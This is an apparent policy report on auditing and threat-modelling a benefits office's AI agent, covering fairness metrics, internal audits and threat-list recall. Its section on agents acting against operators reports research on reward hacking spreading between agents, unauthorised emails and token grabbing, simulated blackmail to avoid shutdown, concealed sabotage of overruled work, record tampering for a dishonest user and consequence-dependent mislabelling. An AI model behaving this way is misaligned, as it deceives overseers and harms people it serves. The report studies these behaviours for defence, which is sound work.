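An overall false-flag rate of 5 per cent can conceal a large difference between groups. Suppose the rate is 4 per cent for 80,000 claimants and 9 per cent for the other 20,000, and that 2 per cent of each group were truly overpaid. Of the 78,400 people in the larger group who were not overpaid, 3,136 are wrongly flagged. In the smaller group, 1,764 of 19,600 are. The total is still 4,900, but the smaller group receives 36 per cent of the wrong flags while making up 20 per cent of claimants.

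The gap grows over time. If each month's errors were independent, 39 per cent of correctly paid people in the larger group would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year, against 68 per cent in the smaller. Real errors tend to repeat, because the same irregular wages look suspicious every month. Fewer people would then be affected, but some would have to prove their innocence repeatedly.

Auditors can measure unequal treatment in several ways. The table applies four of them to the benefits office and to Lighthouse's figures for Amsterdam's first model. The benefits office calculations assume that the model catches 90 per cent of overpayments in both groups.

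| Measure | What it counts | Office: larger / smaller group | Amsterdam: Dutch / non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags as a share of the group | 5.7% / 10.6% | 34.6% / 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of the group's flags | 68.5% / 83.1% | 39.6% / 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the group | 3.9% / 8.8% | 13.7% / 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of those who should have none | 4.0% / 9.0% | 25.9% / 43.9% |

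The smaller group in the benefits office does worse on all four measures. In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants did worse on three, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgement, and the register should name whoever makes such a judgement.

When groups differ in how often they are overpaid, closing one gap can widen another, as Lighthouse Reports found in Amsterdam. At the benefits office, both groups are overpaid at the same rate, so cutting the smaller group's false-flag rate to 4 per cent would close all four gaps. But the office can know that the overpayment rates are equal only by investigating some claims at random.

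The choice of measure also affects how to read DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment of its model. Requests from people aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those from people aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct, so the older group's rate of wrong referrals was more than 2.80 times as high. For non-UK nationals, the model made 2.27 times as many referrals per request, with no significant difference in how often they were correct, so wrong referrals were also more than twice as common. DWP treats a high referral rate as a good sign if the group's referrals are also correct more often. This tests how accurate the referrals were, but not how many people were wrongly referred. The harm was fairly small here, since referral typically delayed an approved request by one day, but a wrong debt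 notice can do far more damage.

Staff can reduce unequal errors. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an analysis of a tool that scores families' risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, in the US. The algorithm alone produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward. Workers cut this to 9 per cent by assessing the whole case and allowing for the tool's limits. A caseworker with five minutes per flag would have little chance of doing the same.

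### The internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR, an audit for an organisation's own staff to carry out before launch. It is named after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is a document produced by the work.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the purpose and look at similar systems elsewhere | The product team's requirements and statement of principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment | The auditor reads about other cities' fraud models before touching the software |
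| Mapping | Find out who is building the system and how, and begin the FMEA | Maps of the people involved and the development process; an engineering overview; a review of past design documents; an interview report | Interviews reveal that nobody approves changes to the agent's instructions |
| Artifact collection | Check that the necessary documents exist | The auditors' checklist; model cards, which describe a model's uses and performance; datasheets, which describe its training data | The datasheet shows that unappealed notices count as confirmed overpayments |
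| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that matter most | Test results; a chart rating each risk high, mid or low | The auditor counts wrong flags by group |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | An updated risk analysis and FMEA; a repair plan written with the engineers; a design history file; a summary report | The auditor recommends a delay until notices include reasons |

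The framework borrows the design history file from makers of medical devices. The file collects all the documents so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions and prove what happened. Raji and colleagues also advise against yes/no questions on checklists, because people can tick them without thinking. For example, "How do you know a payslip covers one month?" takes more thought to answer than "Have you checked the payslips?"

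The framework is easier to follow than to evaluate. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company and its two clients. One client wants photo booth cameras to take a picture when people smile, and the audit leads to better training data and a chance to opt in. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the audit may stall or cancel the project. Only the photo booth example has a nearly complete set of sample documents, and its worst outcome is an unhappy customer.

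Auditors using the framework also judge a system against the organisation's own principles, because there is no universal standard. Raji and colleagues concede that critics find such principles vague, so a company that promises little can pass easily. A public office can avoid part of this problem by using its legal duties as the standard. It must still decide how close two groups' error rates have to be, which the framework does not specify.

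### How auditing has developed since 2020

Auditors have since gained more experience with live systems, and Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how quickly a good result can stop holding. The system used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The city first ran it on recent applications, and experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city changed the weight of cases in the training data, and this difference nearly disappeared. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register then described the model as treating groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

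In a live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to receive a wrong flag, and Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right cases. The city stopped the pilot that November. The model had scored only about 1,600 applications, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Even so, the benefits office should give each bias test an expiry date in the register and repeat it on live applications.

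Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test partly contradicts this, because it found a serious bias before the bias harmed anyone. The pilot supports Weerts, because the later bias appeared only with real applicants.

Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before launch. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The benefits office also needs to compare its model's errors with its caseworkers' errors, or it could reject a biased model and return to an equally biased manual process without knowing it.

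The form of the evidence has changed too. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) criticise yes/no checklists and propose an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence. They build it with STPA and apply it to software that shortlists job applicants. In the benefits office, the claim might be that no notice goes out until a caseworker has read the documents. A log showing that the caseworker opened the file would be weak evidence, because they might not have read it. A record of caseworkers catching planted mistakes would be stronger evidence.

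Some audits are now compulsory. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a bias audit before screening staff with AI, and European law requires outside audits of large online platforms.

### Bringing in the people the system decides about

Claimants can identify harms that officials overlook or accept too readily. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

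The council's objection about rarity would be a useful entry in any register for a fraud model, but an expert could have worked it out with simple arithmetic. Claimants can probably add more by explaining what happens after a notice arrives. Someone who has lived on benefits may know that a claimant will borrow at high interest rather than argue with the office, or will throw the letter away because the last three were mistakes.

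Staff cannot reliably supply claimants' views by imagining themselves as claimants. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* and found claimants less willing than others to accept AI in welfare decisions. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that non-claimants misjudged claimants' views even when the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. The survey concerned preferences about speed and accuracy, so it supports asking claimants but does not show how many new threats they would name.

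The way a team asks about harms affects the answers it gets. Researchers interviewed for *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) often began with broad questions, because direct ones about privacy or security got short answers. One admitted that researchers who choose the threats in advance often forget that participants may care about different ones. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to ask homeless people and service workers about a scoring system. The strips split the system into design choices, such as the task it should perform, so that people could criticise each one without technical knowledge.

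The benefits office could show claimants a strip in which a debt notice arrives and ask what happens next. It should show them its own list of harms only afterwards, since examples can steer the answers. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), which reports on threat-modelling workshops with young women living alone in China, acknowledges this effect. Caseworkers should have their own session, as they may not want to describe shortcuts in front of claimants or managers.

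Consultation can also have no effect on the design. Allegheny County called community engagement a priority for its child-welfare tool, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* found that the official documents treated service providers as the community. The documents did not record the county considering or rejecting the concerns that researchers had heard from affected families. The benefits office should add two fields to each entry, one for who raised the threat and one for how the office responded, and send the response to the people who took part.

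Some evidence from other settings suggests that outsiders identify harms that experts miss. Everyday users have quickly found serious problems in search engines, rating sites and translation software that expert auditors had missed, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used Reddit comments to distinguish four kinds of privacy harm where a well-known expert list has one. It also found people grieving for discontinued AI companions, a harm missing from every expert list it reviewed. Users seldom mentioned harms to society as a whole, so their comments can add to an expert's list but cannot replace it.

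This evidence applies only partly to a benefits office. Those users were commenting on products they had used, whereas most claimants will not know that a model scored them, and the office needs its list before launch. The Amsterdam case is closer, but it covers one city and has no comparison group. A better test would give two teams the same system, let only one work with claimants, and count the valid threats each found. Until someone does this, the main reason to involve claimants is that they know things the office does not. That is reason enough to hold a few workshops, which take little effort compared with the harm of a wrongful eviction.

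### Whether an insider can audit the office

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that an audit can become a way of managing the organisation's reputation. An auditor whose manager has promised the city a launch date may rate a serious harm as "mid", or leave it out.

DWP's record gives this worry some support. An internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public saw it only after a freedom-of-information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. After a parliamentary committee raised the issue, the department promised to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The 2025 assessment covered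 age, reported illness, couples and nationality, of which DWP counted only age as a legally protected characteristic. For other protected characteristics, too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's equality questions. DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it.

The main defence of internal audits is that insiders can see more, and sooner. Outside auditors often have only a model's outputs, while an employee can examine the training data, interview the engineers and ask for changes before anyone receives a notice. Raji and colleagues present internal audits as a complement to external ones, producing documents that outsiders can later check. They also argue that a fixed procedure makes results more credible, because a skipped step leaves a visible gap.

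External auditors are not always more thorough. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) examined the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and criticised the largest accounting firms for an industry-friendly approach to duties that regulators were already investigating. FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, examined those duties and recorded shortcomings. All these firms were external, so that did not explain the difference. In Amsterdam, an outside consultancy approved Smart Check, but the city discovered its failure in its own pilot. Journalists then found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people with children, which the city had not tested.

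An outside auditor needs more than access to the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes how this UK watchdog for citizens' rights looked into possible discrimination by nationality. The watchdog had access to the model on site, was assured that nationality was not a risk factor, and took no further action. That assurance does not rule out discrimination, because Smart Check did not use nationality either and still produced unequal errors.

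The reply is convincing about access and timing, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. The benefits office can reduce the conflict by having its auditor report to the city's audit committee instead of the head of benefits, and by publishing the counts of right and wrong flags for each group. Outsiders could check those counts without seeing anyone's file. Lighthouse did this in Amsterdam by designing tests that the city ran on its own data, with the city returning only totals. The method required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so the office should save a fixed copy of its test data and code before launch.

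## Listing ways the system could act against its operator

An audit examines the rules an office gives its software, but an agent that chooses its own steps may not follow them. The benefits office's agent could invent a date, write to somebody's employer or record a result that contradicts its own notes, even if the rules are lawful, the claimants are honest and no component is broken. The earlier searches can miss these actions because the work may look finished and correct.

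A system can act against its operator in three ways, each needing a different remedy. It games a measure when its work passes a check without achieving what the check is for. It overreaches when it takes a destructive or unauthorised step while honestly trying to complete its task. It defies its operator when it acts against an instruction or misreports its work, even though its notes or reasoning contain the instruction or the true facts. Because this definition of defiance relies on records, the office can investigate it without deciding whether a language model can know anything. The records are imperfect evidence, since a model's written reasoning may omit what actually produced the action.

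| Kind | Register entry | Signs | Limits on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a measure | The software blocks drafts without pay-period dates, so the agent invents dates when a payslip has none | Dates that appear in no document; a sudden fall in blocked drafts | Ordinary software fills in the dates, and the agent cannot edit them; the agent can return a claim as "dates missing" |
| Overreach | The agent emails an employer to check a wage, and so reveals that the office suspects an employee of being overpaid | Messages nobody requested; attempts to use tools the task does not need | The agent has no email account and can only put a question in the caseworker's queue |
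| Defiance | The agent records "no overpayment" on claims where its reasoning predicts that a demand would cause hardship | Notes that conflict with the wage records; results that change with the stated use of the notes | Ordinary software calculates the overpayment; the agent cannot close a claim |

The entry about invented dates comes from a control the office added. Engineers made the software block undated drafts to stop the agent counting two months' pay as one, but it checks only that dates are present, so the agent can pass the check by inventing one. If the agent's instructions also forbid guessing, inventing a date is both gaming and defiance, and the office needs the remedies for both.

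### Cheating that spreads between agents

The most detailed recent evidence on gaming comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

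Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A further experiment traced this cheating to one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, although Vaid describes the cheating as spontaneous. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

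Once cheats entered the shared record, the way the record described them mattered a great deal.

| What agents saw before submitting | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
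| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows mean little. But the two rows with warnings come from the same experiment, and they show how much less effective a warning is after the system has accepted a cheat.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The benefits office should therefore start a new session for each claim.

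Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. The task and the model also make a large difference. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An office shouldn't choose a supplier based on that result, because Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

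Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The office's date check has the same flaw, though, because a payslip without dates can never honestly pass it. Letting the agent return the claim will help, but many of Vaid's agents cheated despite having a similar option. If the software also gives the agent previously approved notices as examples of good work, one invented date that a caseworker missed could be repeated in hundreds of drafts. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the office, that would mean using a notice as an example only after a supervisor has compared it with the payslip.

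### Unauthorised steps in an honest task

An agent can do serious damage while trying to complete an ordinary request. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Van hamme and colleagues analysed a similar threat to the online booking business in their case study. A developer makes a routine request, and the model writes a database command without the condition that limits it to certain records. The command corrupts customers' bookings, triggers wrong refunds and leads to false reports.

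Giving the agent a read-only database account cut their risk score from 6 to 3, because the account cannot run the faulty command, which changes records. The benefits office has already planned a read-only account to limit prompt injection, and the same account also protects against this fault, which involves no attacker.

Developers have seen milder overreach in their own models. According to NDTV, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. In internal pilot use, it had also been aggressive in acquiring authentication tokens, the credentials that give a program access to other systems. An instruction to ask first may not prevent this, because the forbidden step often helps with the task the agent has been given. In the benefits office, an email to the employer would settle what a claimant earned, but the office could not undo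 it, and the claimant might lose the employer's trust or even the job.

For each of the agent's tools, the office should write down the worst result of a single mistaken use. A person should carry out any action that the office could not reverse. The office should also log any actions the agent attempts that the software refuses. If the agent keeps trying to contact employers, caseworkers may need a quicker way to ask employers about unclear payslips.

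Specialists regard this kind of work as important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked permission frameworks for agents as the field's third most important priority. Their ranking is opinion, not evidence that such frameworks prevent harm, and one co-author helped found a company that sells tools for monitoring agents.

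### Models that act against instructions

Most of the evidence of systems defying their operators comes from simulations. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional corporate roles and gave them an opportunity to do wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that an employee who planned to decommission it was having an affair.

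A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models from six developers in different situations. One AI system played the people and tools around each model, and another classified what the model did. The researchers ran each scenario below 20 times per model.

In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment on an AI model and its managers overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. The other 11 models concealed interference only once in a combined 220 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, paused or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

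Another scenario tested whether the agent would obey a dishonest user, a company founder who asks it to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to the founder. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The benefits office should include this threat because its users are not its operator. An agent that helps a caseworker rewrite a file before an appeal follows the user's instructions but acts against the office.

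In the experiment most relevant to the office's record-keeping, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on moral grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The table gives the share of wrong labels for two Claude models, by what the prompt said about their use.

| Stated use of the labels | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
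|---|---|---|
| To train future models not to refuse | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| To train future models to refuse more | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both rows, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Models from other developers mislabelled between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent in the first condition. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so these results don't show that the other models are more reliable in general.

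A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6 per cent of cases, mostly because it declined to choose. An explicit option to decline also reduced wrong labels, but several Claude models still gave wrong labels in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases. The benefits office could define "overpayment" precisely, let the agent answer "cannot decide", and avoid telling it what will happen to the claimant. Before launch, the office could also give the agent the same claims with different stated consequences and compare the answers.

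### What a simulation can show about a live system

One argument for taking these results seriously is that the models were commercial products, not ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. Another is that the conditions in the scenarios, such as access to files and a disagreement with a manager, also exist in real offices. Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Good test results may be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of such recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent.

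A sceptic can answer that researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so 11 runs in 20 is not an estimate of how often sabotage happens in real work. A model that recognises a test might also behave worse, as if it were playing a part. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether recognising the test changed its behaviour. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk (2026)* accepts that behaviour in adversarial tests need not carry over to deployment, but regards that behaviour as a reason to prepare.

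Kutasov and colleagues support part of the sceptical account. They think Claude treated the 2025 scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misconduct. The behaviour could still cause harm, because a real office dispute can also resemble a dramatic story.

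Their training experiments also show why a good test score should be interpreted carefully. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of refusing similar temptations reduced its average misconduct rate across three tests from 22 to only 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. A later model, Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail after training on situations like the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained more broadly. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same tests, but Kutasov and colleagues state that this does not guarantee safety in other situations.

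A simulation can show that a model is capable of certain conduct and which conditions make it more likely, so the worried reader is right that the entries belong in the register. But the sceptic is right about the rates, because a simulation can't establish the likelihood for a different system. The benefits office should write "unknown" in the likelihood field and test the agent in a copy of its own system with realistic claims. It will need many runs, because a model that does nothing wrong in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

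### A developer's assessment of its own model

An office that buys a language model cannot repeat all of the developer's tests, so it has to judge the developer's account of them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, bases its case on three claims. The first is that experience with earlier models and their training gives little reason to expect dangerous goals. The second is that Anthropic's own assessment found no such goals, only limited misconduct in particular contexts. The third is that the model could not undermine that assessment.

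The case depends most on the claim that the model could not undermine the assessment, because finding nothing is poor evidence if the model can hide what the assessors are looking for. Anthropic supports that claim partly by arguing that the model was not very reliable on complex tasks. This argument gets weaker as models improve.

The research organisation METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. Outside review helps here because Anthropic has an interest in the result.

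Even a careful assessment can overstate its evidence. Anthropic (2026) published a similar report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and clarified three days later that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The benefits office should ask its supplier which parts of a safeguard each test covered.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the overall risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic kept that rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1.

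These ratings cover catastrophic harm, so the benefits office cannot use them to estimate how often its agent will invent a date or write to an employer. The office should ask the supplier for results on false reports and unauthorised actions in office work. If the supplier has none, the office should run its own tests.

### How control weakens without a failure

An ordinary risk register treats each failure and control separately, which makes gradual changes across several controls hard to see. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looks for such changes in a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper uses three methods other than FMEA, which it describes as less suited to problems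 that arise from how parts interact.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing responsibilities. A STECA analysis of AI companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant law produced about 50 findings. One was that the documents named somebody who could expand an agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have such a person without mentioning them in public documents. The benefits office can check its own plan by writing down who may remove a permission from the agent, and who does it when that person is on holiday.

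The second method was STPA, and one unsafe action in that analysis was a command to stop the agent that comes too late, either because the warning waits in a queue or because the decision needs several approvals. Suppose the benefits office sends 100 notices a working day and takes two working days to stop the agent after a warning (invented figures). Another 200 notices will go out in that time, even if everyone follows the procedure.

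The remaining method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how normal variations in everyday work can combine into a serious problem. It produced four patterns, which the table applies to the benefits office.

| Pattern | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Several controls loosen together under the same pressure | As the workload grows, managers allow exceptions to the date check, supervisors plant fewer mistakes and caseworkers read faster |
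| A new model arrives before the controls have changed | The supplier updates the model, but supervisors still plant the mistakes that the old one used to make |
| The agent's past work becomes the standard for judging new work | New caseworkers learn what a good notice looks like from notices the agent drafted |
| The agent's explanation shapes the reviewer's judgement | The caseworker reads the draft first and then looks in the payslip for confirmation |

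Controls that loosen together deserve their own entry. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of wrong drafts, so that one wrong draft in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each check starts to miss 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 get through. Each check's owner sees a modest decline, but claimants receive eight times as many wrong notices. If the checks all miss the same 20 per cent of wrong drafts, 200 in 1,000 get through.

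The office should track figures over time, including the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions, the number of drafts per caseworker, and the time between a warning and a stop. It could also have caseworkers calculate the income from the payslip before seeing the draft.

The analysis relied on public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work, and it did not confirm that the patterns occur in any company. It also did not rank the hazards, because it lacked operating data. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it is better suited to analysing overreach and careless approval than an agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. To protect against such an agent, the office needs evidence that the agent cannot edit, such as the original payslips and the software's own record of each action.

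## Estimating what the list has missed

The benefits office has now searched for attacks, accidents, unfair rules and misconduct by its own agent. Its register may hold dozens of entries and still omit the threat that does the most damage. Researchers measure recall, the share of real threats that a team finds, and precision, the share of its entries that describe real threats. If a system has 50 real threats and a team makes 25 entries, 20 of them correct, the recall is 20/50 = 0.4 and the precision is 20/25 = 0.8.

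A reviewer can check precision by reading the entries, but recall is much harder to check because nobody has a full list of the threats to a new system. Researchers have to use a stand-in for that list, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) reports that the stand-in is often a reference model by a single expert. The alternative in the paper's title is to try a method on deliberately vulnerable software.

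### Ten student teams and a checklist

Scandariato and colleagues measured precision and recall for STRIDE. Over two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They used Microsoft's threat trees and had about ten days to finish their reports, which two security experts marked.

The teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall was 0.36, so most of what they reported was correct, but they missed nearly two-thirds of what they could have found. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

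Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall falls to about 0.29. The best team also reported the most incorrect threats, 15, which suggests that an office wanting a full list should accept some incorrect entries at first and remove them later.

Teams that worked longer did not find more threats. The students also rated the method as fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found the search harder tended to find more. The benefits office should therefore give little weight to a team's feeling that its list is complete.

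In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76, their recall was 0.31, and their rate fell to 0.5 correct threats an hour.

This study used STRIDE's own set of trees as the stand-in for the full list of real threats. The experts counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in a tree and applied to the system. They accepted an entry only if it matched a tree, so they would have marked a real threat from outside the trees as wrong. The study therefore shows how fully beginners used a checklist. Their recall for all the real threats could have been even lower, although experienced analysts might do better.

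Using a different version of the checklist may not help much. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students apply STRIDE either to each part of a diagram or to each interaction between parts. They found no significant difference in precision or in the number of correct threats found per hour. The original experiment had found a difference in recall, which the replication did not measure.

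### The missing doses

Incident records make a better stand-in than a checklist because the events happened. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) used them to examine two FMEAs from an English hospital trust. In 2009, two teams from different professions had separately analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The paper compared their results with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009.

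Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59 per cent) were of types that the two teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route for the drug.

A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards mapped the same main steps as the teams, so a poor description of the work does not explain the gap. The teams may have concentrated on ways of giving a drug wrongly and forgotten that a nurse might not give it at all. The FMEA prompt "the function does not happen" would have directed them to this failure. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by listing every way to send a wrong notice and overlooking the refund that nobody sends after a successful appeal.

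The 59 per cent comes from only 22 incidents, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 36 to 79 per cent. Staff also report only what they notice, so a failure that nobody noticed would be missing from both the FMEA and the records. Because the incidents came before the FMEAs, the study did not test whether the teams could predict future incidents. It did show that the trust already had the evidence its teams needed, since anyone who had read the incident reports first would have added omitted doses.

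### Three methods on one company's system

Methods designed for AI also leave large gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to a real company's software, which reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports with the help of language models. The AI-as-a-Service framework (AIaaS) extends STRIDE with known attacks on machine learning. ADMIn organises the search around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI, a software tool, adds items such as prompts to the diagram and draws on published catalogues.

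The stand-in was OWASP's list of ten threats to language-model applications. One of the ten, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply. The table shows which of the other nine each method found, with examples from the benefits office.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | A letter contains a hidden instruction to the agent |
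| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes | A notice includes a neighbour's wages |
| Supply chain | No | No | No | The supplier's update changes how the agent reads payslips |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | False labels enter the investigation records |
| Improper handling of outputs | No | No | No | Collection software takes a sum from the agent's text without checking it |
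| Excessive agency | No | No | No | The agent can change wage records |
| Leak of the system prompt | No | No | No | A notice repeats the agent's internal instructions |
| Misinformation | No | No | No | The agent invents a pay date |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very long uploads use up the month's budget for the language model |

AIaaS covered three of the nine categories. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four, although Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe ThreatFinderAI's support as the broadest. A company that used all three methods would still have covered only those four, so a second method adds little if it covers the same categories as the first.

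The trial tested coverage of categories, which is a weaker measure than recall. A "yes" means that the method led to at least one threat in the category, and dozens of others could still be missing. The researchers applied the methods themselves and left a category blank when the match was unclear, so other analysts might have filled some of the gaps. They examined one system and did not run ordinary STRIDE on it, so the trial cannot show whether the newer methods are better than STRIDE.

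Seven of the company's developers read the results and most valued the entries on prompt injection, poisoning and leaks. One said the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. This suggests that even an incomplete method can find risks a team would miss, though the developers only read a report and did not use the methods themselves.

### Risks on paper and harms in the news

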